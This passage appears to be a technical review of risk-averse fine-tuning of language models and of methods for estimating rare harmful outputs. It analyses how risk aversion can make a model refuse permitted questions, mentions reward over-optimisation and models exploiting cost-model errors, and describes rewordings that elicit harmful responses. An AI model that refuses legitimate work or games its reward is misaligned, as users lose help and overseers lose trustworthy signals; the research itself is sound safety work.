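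In the paper's formula for entropic risk, τ is an aversion coefficient, the inverse of the temperature used so far, so risk aversion vanishes as τ approaches zero. The experiments set τ = 10, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.1. One appendix calls this setting a temperature, but at a temperature of 10, B's value would be 0.498 and training would be almost risk-neutral.

The only random element here is the opponent's response. P is already an average over people, so the measure cannot detect a response that divides them. If half the annotators preferred a response to every alternative and the other half preferred every alternative to it, its win rate would be 0.5 against everything, just like A's. Horwitz and colleagues motivate their method by concern for users whose needs differ from the median, but risk over opponents does not address that concern. Their general framework also allows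 risk over annotators or prompts, though their main experiments use neither, apart from two variants that reweight prompts by the severity of harm.

### Why one model can play both sides

Storing and training two language models takes a lot of memory and compute, so most methods of this kind use self-play, in which one model competes against its own responses. The usual justification is that the payoffs add up to a constant, but this no longer holds when a risk measure is applied to them. If two players toss a coin for a prize of 1, each has a mean payoff of 0.5 but a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.25, so the risk-adjusted payoffs add up to 0 instead of 1.

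Self-play still works because of translation invariance. In the standard notation, the second player's payoff is minus the first player's win rate. For any response the second player gives, this payoff is 1 less than the response's own win rate, whatever the opponent's response. Under a translation-invariant measure, the payoff's risk-adjusted value is also exactly 1 less than that of the win rate. A constant shift doesn't change the exponential tilt, so the two players face the same problem, and a model that is the best reply to itself solves it for both.

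Translation invariance matters less here than the paper suggests, because it is needed only to reconcile the two ways of writing the payoff. If each player's payoff is its own win rate, the game is symmetric under any risk measure that both players share. If one player were risk-averse and the other risk-seeking, the developer would have to train two models.

For training, Horwitz and colleagues use a squared loss called IPO (identity preference optimization). With m for the DPO margin and v for the risk-adjusted win rate, the loss on a pair of responses is

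((m − [v(y) − v(y′)]) / β)²

The model thus learns to make the margin equal to the difference in risk-adjusted win rates. For A and B in the example, the target margin is 0 without risk aversion and 0.17 with entropic risk.

Training may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. In a cyclic game, simple updates can cycle from B to D to C and back. The paper's proofs rule out such cycling only when risk aversion is mild compared with β. In the example, at β = 0.1, they cover aversion coefficients up to about 0.6 and tail fractions above about 0.88. Covering the experiments' settings (a coefficient of 10 and an α of 0.25) would require a β of about 2. At that β, win rates could change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.65, so the model would barely learn. The proofs' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the training curves showed no sign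 of instability.

### How much data each measure needs

The paper also bounds the KL divergence between the true equilibrium and one estimated from n comparisons. The bound is proportional to 1/n for both risk measures, but it includes a factor that depends on the risk setting. For entropic risk the factor is exp(4λ), where λ is the aversion coefficient. For CVaR the paper gives 1/(1 − α)², switching notation so that α is the confidence level. With α as the tail fraction, the factor is 1/α².

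| Setting | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|
| Entropic, coefficient 1 | 55 |
| Entropic, coefficient 5 | 490 million |
| Entropic, coefficient 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 16 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 64 |

The gap reflects the cap on CVaR's weights. CVaR at α = 0.25 multiplies the weight of an opponent's response by at most four, while entropic risk with a coefficient of 10 can multiply a rare response's weight by up to 22,000. Neither bound gives a usable sample size, because both omit a factor that grows with the cube of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model.

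The entropic bound has a more basic problem. Its proof assumes that the data are individual verdicts z, each 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and averages exp(−λz) over them. The definition of the risk-adjusted win rate instead uses exp(−λP), where P is the probability of winning, and more data does not remove this difference. An average over single verdicts depends only on the mean win rate, so the risk aversion disappears. A and B, for example, would both get a value of 0.07 at a coefficient of 10. A developer who wants this kind of risk aversion therefore needs estimates of the win probability for each pair of responses, such as those from a trained judge.

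Even with a perfect judge, the developer sees only a sample of the opponent's responses. Small samples often miss the worst opponents, so the estimated risk-adjusted win rate is too high on average, by an amount proportional to 1/m for m samples. With eight samples in the example, D has a 10% chance of never appearing, in which case B looks safe. B's entropic value is 0.33, but the average estimate is 0.35.

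Horwitz and colleagues reduce this bias by keeping a running estimate of it, computed from the same samples, and subtracting it from each update. They describe this as a second game, in which a fast follower tracks the bias of a slower leader. For entropic risk, the remaining bias is of order 1/m². In a simulated game, the correction cut the squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 15 samples per update, but made almost no difference with 130. They don't mention using it in the language-model training, although those runs used only eight samples.

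The paper gives a bias of exactly zero for CVaR, which holds if the threshold is already at its true value. But training also has to estimate the threshold, and a footnote gives a bias of order 1/m in finite samples. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also state in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* that CVaR gradients estimated from finite samples are generally biased. In the example, averaging the worst two of eight samples gives B a CVaR of 0.27 on average, compared with a true value of 0.20, an error more than three times that for entropic risk.

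### The two measures on the same prompts

For the main experiment, Horwitz and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B-it, which they had fine-tuned on general instructions. They trained it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. During training, a judge model estimated how likely people were to prefer one response to another. The risk-averse runs compared each response with eight opponent responses and combined the eight win probabilities using either entropic risk or CVaR.

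Suppose eight samples give a response win probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. CVaR averages the two lowest at α = 0.25 and uses only the lowest at α = 0.125. Entropic risk with a coefficient of 10 puts 61% of the weight on the lowest, 22% on the next and 17% on the other six.

The tests compared each trained model with eight opponents: the starting model, the same model at four other sampling temperatures, and three small public chat models. A model won a comparison only if the judge preferred its response and a separate cost model rated that response less harmful. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each of four groups of test prompts.

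| Training | Random | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, one opponent sample | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, coefficient 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, coefficient 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
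| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

On random prompts, the best entropic and CVaR settings score the same. Entropic risk leads by three to four points on the other groups, well within the error ranges. The random group has 100 prompts, so each of its figures is based on only 12 or 13. The paper describes its error ranges as standard deviations across runs in one place and as 95% intervals from resampling in another. Either way, the improvement from 27.1 to 37.1 is uncertain. All the models were given the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise, but the table doesn't include one.

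The stricter CVaR setting did worse than the milder one on random prompts, 30.8 against 36.8, although its α matches the tail in the table. Training used the worst eighth of opponent responses to each prompt, whereas the test measured performance on the worst eighth of prompts. A prompt that is hard against every opponent therefore gets no extra weight in training. The stricter setting may also have done worse because it learns from a single opponent response at a time, which makes its signal noisier.

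### Whether robustness comes free

Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk aversion brings "robustness without a performance tax". Their results show no clear loss of average performance. On random prompts, the judge preferred the risk-averse models about as often as the risk-neutral ones. With the entropic coefficient at 10, the win rate on the worst quarter of random prompts rose by 6.6 points, and its ratio to the average win rate rose from 55.6% to 61.9%, so the average must have risen too. Still, a test on 100 prompts could easily miss a drop of a few points in the average win rate. The same judge was also used in training, so only the harm scores come from an independent model.

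The evidence that risk aversion made the model more robust is weaker than the evidence that it had no downside. The risk-neutral model in the table trained with one opponent sample per response, while the risk-averse models used eight, so some of the improvement may come from the extra samples. The appendix compares models that all used eight and describes the risk-averse and risk-neutral ones as "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts. The main text reports that the entropic model's safety win rate there was 1 to 3 points higher. The 10-point improvement on the worst random prompts is therefore poor evidence that risk aversion itself helps.

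When all the models used eight samples, the risk-averse ones did better on harder prompts, most clearly on those involving severe harm. The pattern is nearly reversed when they are compared with the one-sample model. Horwitz and colleagues list the change in win rate on the worst quarter of prompts for five risk-averse models in all four groups. Seven of the 20 changes are negative, and six of those seven are on prompts about severe or mild harm. The largest drop is 4.7 points. Only the entropic model with a coefficient of 10 improved in every group, by 3.1 to 6.6 points.

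That model is the paper's best evidence for risk aversion, since it leads in both comparisons. But Horwitz and colleagues trained entropic models with coefficients of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and CVaR models at three tail fractions, and picking the best of these on the same small test sets tends to overstate how good it is. They tried no coefficient above 10, so the point at which more aversion starts to hurt performance is unknown.

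### Steadier responses and less variety

The risk-averse models were also more consistent. Horwitz and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt and measured how much the win rate varied among them. The variance was roughly 3 to 5 times lower than for the starting model and for EGPO, an earlier risk-neutral method. Both are weak baselines. The EGPO model, a published one from outside the experiment, scored 4.8% on the worst random prompts, while a version retrained in the same setup scored 27.9%. The risk-neutral models with eight samples fell between these baselines and the risk-averse models, so part of the reduction comes from using more samples.

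Horwitz and colleagues present the lower variance as a benefit, because predictable models are easier to deploy where safety matters, but it could also mean less variety. In the four-response example, risk aversion moves probability from B, C and D, each of which beats one alternative decisively, to A, which never wins or loses by much. A user asking for a poem or a list of ideas may be better served by the mix. Less variety would also weaken methods that draw several responses and keep the best, and it would leave later reinforcement learning with fewer approaches to reinforce. The experiment doesn't measure variety. It measures variance in win rates, which would be zero for a model that repeats one mediocre answer, but also for a model that gives very different answers that win equally often.

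## Rare harmful behaviours: what risk aversion catches and what it misses

A harmful behaviour can be too rare for testers to notice and still occur often in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages occurs about 2,500 times a day. Worst-case objectives seem suited to such behaviours because they give bad outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would. How much more depends on the behaviour's probability and severity, and on whether it ever occurs during training.

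### How severe a rare behaviour has to be

Suppose a behaviour has probability p and a loss of S, and every other outcome has a loss of zero. The mean loss is pS. Entropic risk at temperature τ is

τ · log(1 − p + p · exp(S/τ))

The other outcomes contribute 1 − p to the sum inside the logarithm, which is close to 1. The behaviour therefore matters once p · exp(S/τ) is also close to 1, which happens at

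S ≈ τ · log(1/p)

This threshold is 9.2τ for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses, 13.8τ for one in a million and 20.7τ for one in a billion. CVaR has no such threshold. If p is smaller than the tail fraction α, the behaviour lies entirely within the tail and has weight p/α there, so it adds at most pS/α. The table compares the measures for p = 1/10,000 and α = 0.1.

| Severity S | Mean loss | CVaR | Entropic risk | Weight on the behaviour under the tilt |
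|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5τ | 0.0005τ | 0.005τ | 0.015τ | 1.5% |
| 7τ | 0.0007τ | 0.007τ | 0.10τ | 10% |
| 9.2τ | 0.0009τ | 0.009τ | 0.69τ | 50% |
| 12τ | 0.0012τ | 0.012τ | 2.8τ | 94% |

CVaR's weight on the behaviour is 0.1% in every row.

The threshold also limits how rare training is likely to make a behaviour. When p falls below exp(−S/τ), the tilted weight drops under one half and then shrinks in proportion to p. For a behaviour with a severity of 5τ, the threshold is about 0.7%. To keep strong pressure on a behaviour until its rate falls to one in a million, a developer needs a temperature of at most S/13.8. If rewards run from 0 to 1, two responses can differ by at most 1, so the temperature has to be below 0.11 even for a rate of one in 10,000. The value of 0.2 that Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety training would be too high on that scale.

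A KL ball with a fixed radius behaves differently, because its temperature adjusts to the losses. The radius that matches α = 0.1 is log 10. The worst distribution in that ball gives the behaviour a weight q that solves

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = log 10

For p = 1/10,000, the KL ball puts about 32% of its weight on the behaviour, over 300 times as much as CVaR. Here q doesn't depend on S, because the behaviour is the only bad outcome and gets all the extra weight. Real models also have ordinary failures. Suppose 10% of responses have a loss of 1, and the rare behaviour has a loss of S. The ball's weight on the behaviour is then 0.1% at S = 1, 10% at S = 2, 22% at S = 3 and 31% at S = 10, while CVaR's weight is 0.1% at all four values. The KL ball can therefore give substantial weight to much rarer harms than CVaR can, but only if those harms are scored as clearly worse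 than ordinary failures.

### Samples that miss the behaviour

All these weights come from the true distribution, but training uses samples. If the behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of samples | Behaviour with p = 1/10,000 | Behaviour with p = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one FRPO group) | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 128 (one KLDPO batch in the Llama experiments) | 1.3% | 0.013% |
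| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3.0% |

Small groups also cap the weight. In a group of eight, each response starts with a weight of one eighth, and tilting can raise it to 1 at most. Averaged over many groups, the behaviour's weight therefore can't exceed the chance that a group contains it, 0.08%. At the severity threshold, the true tilted weight is 50%. The practical version of entropic risk can thus give a rare behaviour even less weight than exact CVaR does, and lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the cap doesn't depend on it. (FRPO's correction for small groups raises the cap to about 0.15%.)

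Risk-averse training still has some benefit. A model that writes a million responses during training will show the behaviour about 100 times, and risk-averse training can give each of those responses up to about eight times its ordinary weight. But this factor is constant, and far smaller than the factor of 5,000 that the formula gives at the threshold.

A fixed dataset of 1,000 examples usually misses the behaviour too, but if the behaviour appears, the estimate of risk is too high. A single example makes the apparent rate one in 1,000, ten times the true rate. At a severity of 9.2τ, the entropic risk computed from that dataset is 2.4τ instead of 0.69τ.

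### A preference label doesn't record harm

Even when the data contain a dangerous response, the DPO loss doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The loss depends only on which response the annotator chose and on the model's margin. Suppose one pair contrasts a refusal with working instructions for making a poison, and the model has a margin of 3 in favour of the refusal. In another pair, the annotator preferred one pancake recipe to another, and the model has a margin of −1. The loss is 0.05 for the poison pair and 1.31 for the pancake pair, so KLDPO at τ = 0.5 gives the pancake pair 12.5 times as much weight. A high DPO loss means that the model ranks the pair differently from the annotator, and most such disagreements are harmless.

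Asking more annotators to compare responses doesn't measure how severe a harm is. Suppose 95% of them prefer a refusal to poison instructions, and 95% also prefer a polite reply to a rude one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same reward gap, 2.9, because the gap reflects how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. The S in the severity threshold therefore has to come from a source other than these comparisons.

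The separate cost model in Safe RLHF and RAD is closer to what a risk-averse objective needs. But as Chittepu and colleagues describe it, the cost model also learns from comparisons, in which annotators choose the more harmful of two responses, so its scale has part of the same problem. If everyone agrees that one response is slightly worse than another, the model can learn a large gap in cost from a small difference in harm. Direct ratings of severity would give the scale more meaning, but raters would also have to agree on how much worse a recipe for poison is than an insult.

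### Mistakes at the top of the scale

Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a cost model gives a high cost to 90% of harmful responses and, by mistake, the same high cost to one harmless response in 1,000. Then 92% of the high-cost responses are harmless. Tilting and CVaR depend only on the cost, so 92% of the weight they put on high-cost responses goes to harmless ones. A lower temperature raises the total weight on high-cost responses but leaves this proportion unchanged. If the harmless responses in this group have higher costs than the harmful ones, tilting gives them an even larger share of the weight.

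Missed harms are harder to notice than false alarms, which can show up as unnecessary caution. The 10% of harmful responses that the cost model misses get no more weight than safe ones. If these misses share a cause, such as a kind of harm that the annotators never saw, training may never correct them. Training can also teach the language model to exploit the cost model's errors. Liu and colleagues, whose risk-conditioned model takes α as an input, acknowledge that learned reward and cost models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement and that optimising against them may produce only superficial improvements.

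Wrong preference labels cause the same trouble in KLDPO. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Liu, 2026) addresses this by applying the worst case to the label itself, using a total-variation ball around each recorded ranking of several responses. With two responses, the adversary can give the opposite label a probability of up to ρ, and the model that minimises the worst-case loss has a confidence of 1 − ρ in the recorded preference. The method doesn't give pairs more weight for having a high loss, so a wrong label can't dominate a batch, but a rare and dangerous pair gets no extra weight either. In Liu's experiments, the method kept most of its performance on clean labels and did better than the standard loss on noisy ones.

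### Whether averages hide harm

Chaudhary and colleagues argue for risk aversion because good responses can offset bad ones under a limit on average harm. Suppose 9,999 responses in 10,000 have a harm score of −1 and the last has a score of 5,000. The average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. CVaR over the worst tenth is 4.0 and entropic risk at τ = 500 is 582, so both would exceed that limit.

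The experiments with RA-RLHF and RAD support the argument, but only for common failures. Even with RAD's CVaR version, about 3% of responses were unsafe. If only one in 10,000 were unsafe, a batch would rarely contain an unsafe response to learn from.

Developers can also give rare harms more weight without a risk measure. Minimising entropic risk over a set of outcomes is the same as minimising the average of exp(L/τ), which is an ordinary average of transformed losses. A developer who knows that poison instructions are 5,000 times worse than a rude reply can therefore put that ratio into the loss directly and minimise the mean. Risk aversion is more useful when the scores rank outcomes correctly but squeeze them into a narrow range, as a reward model's scores may. The temperature τ then determines how much extra weight the worst responses get, so a developer who picks τ by benchmark scores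 is making a judgement about severity without examining it.

### Refusals and lost variety

Refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid a low reward. Suppose a refusal always gets a reward of 0.3, while an answer gets 0.8, except for one time in 10,000 when it goes badly wrong and gets −1. The mean reward for answering is 0.7998. At τ = 0.2, the certainty equivalent of answering is 0.68, so the model should still answer. At τ = 0.1, it is −0.08, and refusing becomes the better choice. For every 10,000 users, refusing then lowers the reward by 0.5 for almost all of them and raises it by 1.3 for one, on average.

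That trade could be right for a question about drug doses, where a reward of −1 may badly understate the harm, but it would be wrong for a question about cooking. If the −1 came from a scoring mistake, the refusals would not prevent any harm. Chittepu and colleagues note that stronger training for harmlessness can lead to refusals, but among RAD's risk-averse versions, only the CVaR one was less helpful than Safe RLHF, so risk aversion can reduce helpfulness but doesn't always. Including harmless prompts in training, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did, discourages refusals.

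Liu and colleagues argue that excessive caution can also reduce diversity, and suggest a larger α for casual conversation and creative writing. There is less direct evidence for the loss of diversity, since the preference-game experiment didn't measure it.

A developer may also wrongly assume that a model trained on a worst case is safe in the actual worst case, and an ordinary test may not reveal the mistake. If testers sample 1,000 responses and find no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful responses is below 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.3%, which is 30 times one in 10,000, the test would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harm.

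### Worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to reduce the pessimism of worst-case training. They assume that, for each prompt, the true rewards differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total across all responses. Standard robust optimization maximises the language model's reward under the worst such error. Their method instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the model's reward and the reward it could have earned under the same error by choosing the best response.

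With π_i for the probability of response i and r_i for its learned reward, the two objectives for one prompt are

worst-case reward: maximise Σ π_i · r_i − δ · max π_i

worst-case regret: minimise δ + max(r_i − δ · π_i) − Σ π_i · r_i

The first formula penalises the most probable response, however good its score. In the second formula, the hedging depends on the scores. For the earlier example of four responses, the two formulas give the following probabilities.

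| Response | Reward | Worst-case reward, δ = 0.4 | Worst-case regret, δ = 0.4 | Worst-case reward, δ = 3 | Worst-case regret, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 50% | 87.5% | 25% | 38% |
| Good | 0.7 | 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 28% |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

At δ = 0.4, worst-case regret keeps most of the probability on the excellent response, so it is less pessimistic. In training, the method adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards, and the bonus is largest for responses that score well but have a low probability.

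Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF with a small reward model, and evaluated it with a larger one. As training continued, scores from the small reward model kept rising after scores from the larger one had peaked, which is called reward over-optimisation. They compared the peak scores from the larger reward model, measured as improvement over the initial model and averaged over five seeds.

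| Method | Peak score from the larger reward model | Score from the training reward model at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full version spreads the bonus over several responses and increases δ as the model drifts from its starting point. Without these two changes, worst-case regret did slightly worse than GRPO. The larger reward model also guided the choice of settings, which may have helped the full version. But both versions did much better than worst-case reward, so the experiment supports the claim that standard robust training can be too pessimistic.

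The theory is less convincing. Wang and colleagues prove that a model trained to minimise worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as one trained to maximise worst-case reward, whenever the learned rewards rank the responses correctly. But under that assumption, a model that always gave the top-ranked response would earn the most true reward, so hedging would be unnecessary.

Worst-case regret doesn't solve the problem of rare harms. It spreads probability over more responses to hedge, and the model approaches a uniform distribution as δ grows. In the example, plain reward maximisation never gives the harmful response, while worst-case regret gives it 8% of the time at δ = 3 and worst-case reward gives it 25%. Greater doubt about the reward makes the harmful response more common under both worst-case objectives. The main experiments measure only average reward, so they don't show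 how the method affected rare harmful responses.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

One way to estimate the rates of rare behaviours that ordinary tests miss is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This probability is above zero even for a query that the model almost always refuses, so a test can yield information without producing a failure.

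The forecasting method uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the queries' rarity. Suppose the line puts the top 1% of queries at a probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies the logarithm of p by five sixths. The forecast probability is about 0.007% for the most dangerous query in 10,000, and about 0.03% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

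When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 72% across a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

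Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other phrasing of the same instructions. A smaller test with sampled responses also gave accurate forecasts. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

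### Estimating rates too low to observe

Research on estimating such low rates directly goes back to Wu and Hilton in 2024. They asked how often a random input makes a given token the model's most likely next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Only the input is random, because the model always picks its most likely token.

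Several papers from 2026 instead fix the prompt and study the randomness in the response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first asked five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without trying to trick them. The table shows the share of questions with at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, most likely token at each step | 10,000 sampled responses |
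|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model decided which responses were harmful. At this scale, if it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of questions would have at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, since even if every flag for Olmo were false, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's responses, most of Llama's 74% probably reflects harmful responses.

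To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the altered model made a response 1,000 times as likely, it counts as one thousandth of a response. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

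Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to make it better at eliciting harm. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A behaviour that is rare on average may therefore be common for a few prompts. A group of eight responses to the second question has an 81% chance of including a harmful one, so finding the right prompt helps far more in catching such behaviour than increasing the group size.

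### How far the newer estimators reach

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use exponential tilting to find rare responses. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the change, so that the results follow a tilted distribution. Entropic risk takes its weights from the same distribution, but the program draws samples from it. The program then combines samples from several temperatures to estimate the original probabilities. They tested the method on readability and response likelihood in a small model trained on children's stories, not on harmful behaviour.

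*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues' method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then uses the copy for importance sampling. On one type of event, the appearance of particular tokens, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, even after accounting for the training of the copy.

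These estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate and a true probability below one in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The accuracy figures are trustworthy because Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could work out independently, but harmful behaviour is harder to define than the presence of a token.

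The weighted ensemble method works without altering the model. It generates many partial responses, groups them by signals inside the model, then copies responses from the rarer groups and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate stays correct on average. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, Liu, Didier and colleagues used 14,336 samples per run. Ordinary sampling would have found no example 84% of the time. The best versions of the method found one in at least 94% of runs, and their average estimate was within 5% of the reference value. But estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

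This method is also more accurate when the definition of harm changes. In another test, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as harmful, without taking new samples. At the loosest definition, estimates from two importance-sampling methods were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original definition. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

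### Supplying the missing cases

Researchers do not appear to have tested any risk-sensitive fine-tuning method on harmful behaviours as rare as one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned model uses tail fractions of 0.1 and above, RAD's CVaR version uses the worst tenth of costs, and the preference-game results cover the worst eighth of prompts. The estimators described above measure rare behaviours but don't train models to avoid them.

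Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, is the most direct source of examples. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, risk-averse training needs enough difficult cases in each batch. If a developer adds enough red-teaming examples to raise a behaviour's share of the training data from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the severity threshold falls from 9.2τ to 2.3τ, and CVaR at α = 0.1 can put all its weight on the behaviour. But ordinary training on the same data would also give the behaviour 1,000 times its former weight. To show that risk aversion adds anything, both methods must be trained on the same red-teaming data. The comparison of FRPO with GRPO did this, using a training set in which half the prompts were harmful.

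Red-teaming doesn't measure how often a failure would happen in normal use, and the enriched dataset no longer represents that use. Importance sampling could supply examples while accounting for their true frequency. Training could sample responses from a model altered to show the behaviour more often, then estimate entropic risk using weights that correct for the change. If the altered model shows the behaviour in 10% of its responses, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of including it, compared with 0.08% for the original model. The weights would have to stay stable as the trained model moved away from the original, and the altered model would still miss any harm it had not learned to produce.

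Testing whether such a method cuts a behaviour's rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would take roughly 470,000 ordinary responses from each model, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the reduction in sample size that Angell and colleagues found with importance sampling carried over, 25,000 to 50,000 would be enough. The judge would also need a false-alarm rate well below one in 10,000, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags a response, rightly or wrongly.
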